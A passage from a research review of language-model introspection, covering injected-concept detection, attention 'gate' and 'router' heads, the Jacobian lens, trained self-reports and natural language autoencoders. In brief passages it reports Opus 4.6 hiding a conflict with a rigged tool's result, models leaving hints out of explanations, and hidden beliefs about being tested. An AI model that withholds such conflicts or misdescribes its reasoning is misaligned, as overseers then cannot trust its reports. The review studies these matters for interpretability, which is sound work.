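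Lederman and Mahowald's control questions show that an injection can easily make a model answer yes to something false. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% of its coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect real injections more often than it made either of these false claims, and Lederman and Mahowald treat this difference as evidence of introspection. At many other layers, though, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

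A content-agnostic signal, which indicates that something is unusual but not what it is, would be of little use for describing ordinary processing. Recalling a date is not unusual, and a model could not use such a signal to distinguish recalling a date from checking one.

### Gate heads and router heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, investigates which attention heads produce such reports in three smaller models. Each prompt lists ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with the label of the affected token or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own text as evidence, and no second model has to judge the reply.

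| Model | Right position after an injection | Right "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The table gives averages over six sets of labels, but accuracy varied widely with the labels. Gemma found the position in 84% of trials when the labels were digits in order, but in 39% when they were number words in random order. With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection, so it usually reported a change that had not happened. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Still, accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, so the models were not merely responding to a large disturbance.

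Zou and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible by copying head outputs between runs. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, at most 4.2% of any model's total, affected whether the model reported a position at all. Copying these heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model report a position more often. Copying in the other direction, with a separately selected set of 32 heads, made it answer "none" more often. The researchers call these gate heads.

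One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. After an injection, they attend more to the token right after the affected one. When the researchers injected a concept at one position but pointed the heads at another, the second position became the most frequent answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

Crossed patches, which give the gate heads and router heads outputs from different runs, show how the two groups work together. If the gate heads receive outputs from a run with an injection at position 3 and the router heads receive outputs from a run with one at position 7, the model usually answers 7. If the gate heads' outputs come from a run without an injection, the model reports positions less often, even when the router heads' outputs come from a run with one.

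This is good evidence of two stages by the standard for testing pipeline accounts, because each group has its own job and the researchers could disturb each one separately. A model asked how it found the position might well say that it first noticed a change and then located it, which would roughly match the mechanism but is also what anyone would say.

Macar and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement using transcoders, the interpretable stand-ins used to build attribution graphs, according to Zou and colleagues. Early features that carried evidence of an injection suppressed later features that produced the default answer, "no". Similarly, a familiar name switches off a default refusal in Haiku. Lederman and Mahowald also found signs of a default "no". Even when the models they tested denied an injection, the injection had often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more probable relative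 to "no" in the middle layers, before later layers reduced it again.

### The anomaly objection

Singh and colleagues (2026) object that generic anomaly detection could explain these results. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to a change inside its own casing but does not introspect. Singh and colleagues ask for evidence of a second-order process about the model's own state that researchers can separate from the first-order response to the disturbance.

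Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change does count as introspective access, provided that the report meets the requirements of grounding and internality and that the change doesn't simply translate into the words of the answer. Their task rules out the simplest kind of translation. A vector for bread has no obvious tendency to produce the label "6", and the heads that determine whether the model reports anything are different from those that choose the label.

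The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the gate heads might respond to any activation that doesn't fit its surroundings, as an anomaly detector would. The crossed patches separate detecting a change from locating it, but they don't show that the model represents the change as a change in itself.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers put injected concepts into the model themselves, so experiments with them provide little evidence about which of its own contents a model can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied that question, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They count a representation as verbalizable if, across many contexts, it tends to make the model say a particular word, immediately or later.

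They measure this with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. For layer l, they compute

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

h_l,t is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then turns an activation h_l into a ranking of words:

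lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U (the model's own final step) gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps the general tendency to say a word.

The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix. The tuned lens has a different weakness for this purpose, because it is trained to predict the final answer. On a two-step question with the intermediate answer "Mars" and the final answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens already showed "red" at 38% of the depth.

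In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, it often shows ideas that are neither in the text nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, it shows the next token. The middle band roughly covers the second and third of the four depth stages that Lad and colleagues proposed.

The start of this band could be an artefact of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked for it without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, and measured how close each layer's activation was to either country. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it usually settled near one country or the other. So something in the network does change at that point, though earlier layers might still hold reportable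 contents in a form the lens can't read.

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding together a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

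### Whether reports depend on the J-space

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and was about to answer "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby in its activations, it answered "Rugby". Some link between these vectors and the model's answers is unavoidable, because the lens selects vectors for their effect on words. To test whether a concept's other representations could also cause a report, the researchers took concept vectors like Lindsey's and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

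The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped at the same strength. The remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed, so that effect had also passed through the J-space.

The researchers also adapted the injected-thought experiment by starting the model's reply with a claim that it had detected something. With no injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had also ranked high on the J-lens while the model read the question. When they injected a concept such as lightning only into the user's message, the model named it in most trials. The word did not appear elsewhere in the reply.

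This is hard to reconcile with the content-agnostic account, because the injection had stopped before the reply began. In Qwen, stopping it that early made correct naming much rarer. The two experiments used different models and different vectors, and only Anthropic's supplied the claim of detection in advance. A model may be able to recover the content of an earlier activation once something prompts it to do so. The default guess of "elephant" may also be less arbitrary than it seems, since the model could have been reading a concept that was present in its activations but that nobody had injected.

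The researchers traced part of the mechanism behind these reports. A small group of attention heads, mostly in the first half of the middle band, copies J-space contents between positions. Disabling the 1% of heads that did this most cut reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce them. At least in this task, then, a later description can draw on earlier contents through known components.

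### Swapping an intermediate step

The J-space also holds contents that a model uses without saying them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to identify a spider, and "spider" appears on the J-lens partway through. The researchers exchanged spider for ant using

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two J-lens vectors, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c measures how much of each vector the activation h contains. σ swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

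On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The result extends the Dallas experiment, in which replacing Texas with California changed the capital the model named.

Swapping in the vector for "ant" could also change the answer directly, if that vector happened to partly encode "6". Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the animal swap with a swap of the answers themselves. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it.

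They also checked whether the model used another representation of the intermediate answer. Across 90 questions, they built a separate vector for each intermediate answer without using the lens. Swapping the J-space part of this vector changed the model's answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when they held the J-space values fixed. So when these models answer in two steps, they mostly use the intermediate result in a form that they can also report.

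Numbers were an exception. In another experiment, the researchers swapped country, month, animal or number words in several kinds of prompt. Swapping France for China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps gave the predicted answer, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representations of them don't align with the vectors for the words.

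This may help explain why Haiku described addition inaccurately. Its graph contained features for "a sum near 92" and "a sum ending in 5", neither of which has a one-word name. If such features lie outside the J-space, the school method might be the only description readily available. This is only a possibility, because Gurnee and colleagues did not examine that sum, and larger numbers do appear on the J-lens in other calculations.

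### Reports and processes that use different copies

A model may report one internal content while its behaviour depends on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the model's J-space while it read the question that followed. The model then identified the language as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern appeared across eight passages.

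The model evidently represented the language in more than one form, using the one in the J-space to answer questions and something else to write. If the J-space form were swapped from Spanish to French, a model might well describe itself as writing in French while it wrote in Spanish. Its report would depend on a real internal state, but not on the one that controlled the writing.

Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires some record of line length. No numbers appeared on the J-lens while it did this, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared on the J-lens and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

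The question had put the count into a form the model could report. Now suppose a user asks why the model broke the line where it did, and it replies that the line had reached 46 characters. The number would be right, and the model would have represented it before replying. But it might have formed that representation because of the question, after using a different one to break the line. Finding a stage's result in the J-space during an explanation is therefore not evidence that the model used the result in that form when it produced the original answer.

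A model can also leave out content that is ready to be reported. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by choosing an option it had previously rejected, the word "BUT" became prominent on the J-lens. The model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. Something similar may happen when a model leaves a hint out of its explanation. If so, the omission would not show that the hint was inaccessible.

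### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a narrower or wider range of layers. They kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply block its output.

Even the widest suppression hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's performance at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or grammar, picking the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. Its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also dropped well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers and writing sonnets.

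The researchers describe this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but they have no way to predict which kind a new task will use. Part of the result may also be due to how the model had to answer. In the tasks it could still do, it could mostly choose from options or copy from a text, while in the others it had to come up with the words itself. Its performance on trivia fell, even though a trivia question may need only one fact. Suppressing the J-space might therefore make it harder for the model to find a word, as well as to reason towards one, despite the precaution about likely next tokens.

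The model's performance on school maths problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This is harder to explain as trouble finding words, since the working is longer than the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing steps down reduces a model's need to hold them internally. A written carry could replace an internal one in the same way.

Suppressing the J-space also changed how models described themselves. Asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in flatter and more mechanical language. Its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way. The J-space evidently supports vivid descriptions of experience in general, so this result gives no reason to think that a model's vivid descriptions of itself are more accurate than its flat ones.

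### Contents, operations and order

"I thought of Texas" reports a content, while "I looked up the state and then its capital" reports two operations and their order. The J-space experiments give reasonable support for reports of contents, at least when the content has a short name and the model used it in that form. Reports of operations and their order need further information.

Some words that the J-lens shows seem to name operations. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed "opposite" before "big". In another task, the model had to repeat or change its previous choice depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reversed the choice. A model could perhaps report an operation by reading such a label.

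A label such as "arithmetic" may identify the task without describing how the network performs it. That label appeared while the model was silently working out 3² − 2, and it would fit equally well whether the network carried digits or used parallel paths. It would therefore support the model's report that it did some arithmetic, but not that it carried the 1.

A model that can report its intermediate results may still be unable to report the order in which it computed them. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that patching confirmed this order. A researcher can see the order by comparing layers, but the model would need some internal record of which number came first. The lens doesn't show whether the model has such a record. The researchers note that the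 lens treats the contents as a loose collection, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. A correct report of the order wouldn't prove that a record exists either, because a model with access to 21 and 42 could work out their order from the expression.

The experiments described here test a model's reports of contents, positions and intentions. None tests whether a model can name an operation it performed or put its steps in order. An experimenter could test order with a calculation such as (3 × 7) + (2 × 13), where the model might compute either product first. If the J-lens showed 21 and 26 at different depths, the experimenter could ask which came first, then suppress the earlier one until after the other had appeared and ask again. If the answers matched the order inside the network even when it differed from the left-to-right order of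 the text, reading the expression could not explain them.

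## Self-reports improved by training

The experiments on injected concepts mostly tested models as their developers released them. Other researchers have studied how training changes self-reports, some by training models on the reports themselves and others by training them only on the behaviour that the reports describe.

### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained language models to make choices on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had randomly generated preferences, and the training examples contained only the character's choices. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute.

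The random preferences are the most important part of the design because general knowledge about shoppers won't produce the right description of a character who, for example, likes loud washing machines and cares little about price. If the character sensibly preferred quiet, cheap machines, a model could use common sense both to make the character's choices and to describe them, and the two would match even if the report did not depend on how the model chose.

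Plunkett and colleagues found that the models could report their learned weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement partly carried over to other kinds of decisions.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first part with open models, so that they could look for the mechanism. Each of their characters judges one class of objects by five attributes, with a weight between −100 and 100 for each. The character's score for an object x is

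U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and the fraction shows how far the object's value lies along that attribute's range. Suppose Gregor Samsa has a weight of 100 on noise, −40 on price and 0 on everything else. A machine 80% of the way up the noise range and 50% up the price range scores 80 − 20 = 60. One at 30% and 10% scores 30 − 4 = 26, so the model learns to choose the louder and dearer machine.

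After training, the researchers estimated the weights that best explained the model's own choices. In separate conversations, they asked it to state its weights as numbers, so it could not infer them from choices it had just made. This gave three sets of weights for each character: the target weights p, the weights p̂ that the choices revealed, and the reported weights p̃. They computed two scores:

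decision performance = correlation of p̂ with p

faithfulness = correlation of p̂ with p̃

Faithfulness here means how accurately the report describes what the model does, even where the model has learned its task imperfectly.

After 1,000 training steps on 100 characters, Qwen3-32B scored 0.82 on decision performance but only about 0.25 on faithfulness. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. The researchers never trained the model on reports, so its ability to describe the preferences came from training to act on them, and it developed much later than the ability to act.

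Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about equally well but did not learn to report them. The 4B and 8B models (with 4 and 8 billion parameters) had negative faithfulness scores, so their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Before training, all the models above 0.6B had described their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, a problem that random preferences are meant to remove.

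The models in these results answered without written reasoning. When the researchers let the 32B model reason in writing, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training and did not collapse early on. The model may have been able to work out in writing what it would choose, but the researchers did not test this, and the result comes from a single run.

### Where the model stores its preferences

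Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters, which are small additions to a model's layers, and left the original weights fixed. They could therefore undo the training in some layers and keep it in others.

The researchers removed the adapter's layers one after another, starting from either end of the 64-layer network, and tracked how well the choices and reports still matched the target preferences. In the checkpoint with accurate reports, the match changed five or six layers earlier than in the other checkpoint. The researchers suggest that a model's existing mechanism for putting knowledge into words reads from a certain depth, so preferences stored in later layers could still guide choices but not descriptions.

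One checkpoint had three times as much training as the other, so they differ in more than where they store preferences. A second experiment controlled the location directly. When adapters covered all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model could not report its preferences accurately. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. When they froze the early layers and trained only later ones, faithfulness was about zero or negative, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer parameters.

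The researchers also tried two of Google's Gemma 4 models. Only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, produced accurate reports, and it also stored the preferences early. But its reports did not lag behind its choices. In some runs the two improved together, and in others the reports never became accurate. The delay may therefore be specific to the Qwen3 runs, but results from both model families support the link between early storage and accurate reporting.

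### Shared weights as evidence of grounding

An accurate report of Samsa's preferences could still lack grounding. During training, a model might store the preferences twice, once for choosing and once for describing. The two copies would agree, but changing the one that guides choices would not change the description. If the same weights produce both the choices and the report, changing those weights should change both, as grounding requires.

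To look for shared weights, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters, each for one new character, on top of either the early or the late checkpoint. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well, but faithfulness was above 0.9 for the model built on the late checkpoint and below 0.3 for the one built on the early checkpoint.

They then used gradients to estimate how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices, and separately how much it contributed to the reported numbers. This gives two long lists of scores, a_choice and a_report, which they compared using

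attribution similarity = (a_choice · a_report) / (‖a_choice‖ ‖a_report‖)

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others averaged 0.08 (the confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36). The adapter's contribution to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups, but its contribution to choices peaked at layer 38 in the models with accurate reports and at layer 49 in the others.

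Gradient scores only approximate the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the effect. This is good evidence that choosing and reporting use shared weights in those models.

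The comparison between checkpoints is weaker evidence that sharing explains the accuracy. Every accurate model was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so any other change between the two could have contributed. A comparison within the early checkpoint avoids this problem. Across its 100 characters, the correlation between attribution similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), which the researchers call "a sign of life".

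The scores of the two groups also overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's report is inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly through a separate mechanism. They treat high similarity as enough evidence that a report is accurate. That claim seems too strong, given the weak correlation within one model.

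Reported weights summarise which attributes influenced the model's choices and by how much, but not how the model computed those choices. Two networks could have the same attribute weights even if one compares the machines attribute by attribute and adds up the results, while the other applies a collection of rough rules. The model also gives its report in a new conversation, so the report describes a standing preference rather than what happened in a particular decision.

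### Predicting the results of experiments on a model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to state facts about their own internal workings. They first collected the facts with standard interpretability methods, then trained explainer models to answer three kinds of questions about them.

In the first task, a feature from the target model's residual stream replaced a word in the explainer's input, and the explainer had to describe the kind of text that activates the feature. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names". In the second, the explainer had to predict the result of activation patching. For example, if researchers patch activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of", the explainer must predict whether the target model still answers "France"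 and, if not, what it outputs instead. In the third, the target had answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

| Question | Target model | Trained to explain itself | Different model, trained | Target model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to (similarity to a reference description, out of 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
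| Result of a patch (fully correct) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint (fully correct) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The different model is Qwen3-8B in the first row and Llama 3.1 8B in the others. All scores come from questions outside the training set. The untrained scores are very low for patches and hints. Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Training therefore corrected an omission similar to the one in the studies of planted hints.

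The comparison between columns tests the privileged access hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The target model beat the unrelated model on all three questions and learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on descriptions of its own features and activations, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were mostly lower than Llama's.

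But models closely related to the target described its features as well as the target did. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, scored 77.0 at describing Llama 3.1 8B's features, and an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-trained version scored 57.1 and Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43.5. If the advantage came from a model describing itself, the related models should have done worse.

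Results from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B suggest a likelier cause. Its vectors are longer than the 8B model's, so it needs a learned translation between the two formats. It scored 63.9 when the translation started from random values, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the translation to match the two models' activations. They conclude that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. This fits the argument in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models explain themselves well because they already use the right internal format.

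The advantage on hints may come simply from the explainer giving the same answers as the model it explains. To predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen3-8B could ignore the hint and answer the question itself. The prediction would usually be right because both have learned the same facts and make the same errors, and the copy would not need access to how the hint had influenced the original answer. The scores for patches are harder to explain this way because the explainer has to interpret an inserted vector, though having learned the same facts about Paris and Rome would help there too.

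In every case, the trained copy explains the original model, which stays fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The explanations also depend on the quality of the labels used in training. Of 100 feature descriptions that an automatic judge had scored at zero, the researchers attributed about 27 to clear mistakes by the explainer and more than 40 to poor reference labels.

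### Turning an activation into text

Training on labels limits a model to questions that researchers can already answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by training on reconstruction. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

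Let h be the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the verbalizer for text that helps it do so. On a scale where always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

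This objective does not require readable English, let alone true statements. Copies of the model produced nonsense at first, because they had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read a text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learned to describe thoughts from these guesses, and a penalty during later training kept its style close to theirs.

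To test whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions, they changed the model's activation at the newline to

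h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and one version became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. The description of the plan was therefore good enough to alter the rhyme, though adding the concept of a mouse might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything.

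Another edit is less open to that objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and pushed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random push of the same kind had less effect. The edited text did not name a number to choose, so the activation apparently held something that came before the choice. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

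The verbalizer also invents details. Given a text on Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about its details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They advise readers to give more weight to themes and repeated claims, check statements about the text against the text, and confirm any hypothesis about the model by another method. They also tested whether the descriptions passed information between the two parts in a hidden code, by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

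### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine an activation that is strong on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the verbalizer describes as "the model deciding to soften bad news". Information about the vocabulary helps to identify the activation, but the reconstructor may not need the claim about softening bad news, which describes the activation's function. If so, deleting that claim would leave the score unchanged, and a false claim about the function would not lower the score unless its wording moved the reconstruction away from the target.

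The objection applies to descriptions of stages. Suppose the verbalizer reads an activation from a model answering the question about the Berlin Wall. It could write "The Berlin Wall and 1989; the model is recalling the date" or "The Berlin Wall and 1989; the model is checking the date." Both might lead to almost the same reconstruction, because the event and the year provide most of the information that identifies the activation. The wrong-date test described earlier could distinguish the two descriptions.

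*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports the objection. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. In the first phase of training, one was trained on Claude's usual guesses, and the other on guesses Claude wrote after being told to make every statement false. After the full training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, even though an automatic judge rated 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text as wrong.

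The researchers suspect that a few true elements accounted for most of the performance, because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which described the end of the text, still reached 0.67.

The judge also accepted few of the ordinary version's claims, only 7.6% at the end of training, down from 21% before the reconstruction phase. These figures come from one small model and a small training set. Claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were judged true much more often, 64% of the time for themes and 24% for details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so of the two systems, the one with better reconstruction gave less accurate descriptions.

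Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some pressure towards truth in their method, since deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But Šekrst and Geld point out that all of those claims were about the text the model had read. Nobody ran the same test on claims about what the model was doing.

The safeguards partly answer the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to support each of their case studies, rather than treating a good reconstruction as proof. Šekrst and Geld reply that such methods are least available where people most want to use the tool, for example to find out whether a model secretly believes that it is being tested. Experiments can show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested, because it might only reflect that a prompt looks artificial.

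That reply is strong for beliefs and hidden goals but weaker for stages of a calculation, where a description can give definite predictions. Šekrst and Geld propose a check that would work well for such stages. A researcher would edit only the clause about function and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the clause remains unverified. If it does, the researcher pushes the model's activation in the direction of that change and sees whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

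### Training a model to describe its stages

None of these studies trained a model to describe a sequence of stages and then showed that its descriptions were accurate. They tested only self-reports about preferences, single features and the results of single interventions. A natural language autoencoder reads one layer at one token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model runs.

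In their closest case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's texts at different tokens suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that stored answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The account has two stages in the right order, but people, not Opus 4.6, assembled it from separate descriptions and then checked it.

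An experiment on reports of stages could adapt the idea of random preferences by assigning procedures at random. Suppose "blick" and "dax" are invented operations that both return three times the sum of two numbers, so blick(4, 5) and dax(4, 5) are both 27. The experimenter trains the network to compute blick by adding first, which gives 9 and then 27, and dax by multiplying first, which gives 12 and 15 and then 27. The experimenter would randomly assign one of these orders to each of a hundred such names. Both orders always give the same answer, so neither common sense nor the output reveals which one the network used.

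Ordinary training would not guarantee that the network followed the assigned order, so the experimenter would also have to train it on interchange interventions. For blick(4, 5), replacing the 9 with a 4 should change the answer to 12. For dax(4, 5), replacing the 12 with a 6 should change the answer to 21, because the 15 stays the same. The experimenter would keep only the names that passed this test on new numbers. They should also pass an ablation test, since the swapped carry in Llama 3.1 8B worked through dimensions that the model barely needed.

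The experimenter would train the model to describe its procedure correctly for 80 of the names, for example "I added the numbers and then tripled the sum". The test would use the other 20, for which the model had learned the procedure but had never seen a description. Guessing would be right half the time. A different model trained on the same descriptions should do no better, because the text contains no clue to the order of the steps. Neither should a copy of the original model trained with the descriptions shuffled among the 80 names. If the original model did much better than both, it would have to be using information about its own procedures.

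It might still be using stored knowledge about each name, much as Qwen3-32B could state Gregor Samsa's preferences without making a choice. To test a report on one run, an experimenter could patch activations from "dax" into the calculation of blick(4, 5), confirm that the network now multiplied first, and ask how it got 27. Since the conversation would look the same as before, a model relying on stored knowledge about blick would still say it had added first.

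If the model instead said it had multiplied first, it might have read the patched name rather than the steps. The experimenter could check by applying the same patch only after the calculation had finished. If the description changed just as often, it depended on the name. If it changed only when the network had multiplied first, that would be good evidence the model can report the order of its own steps.
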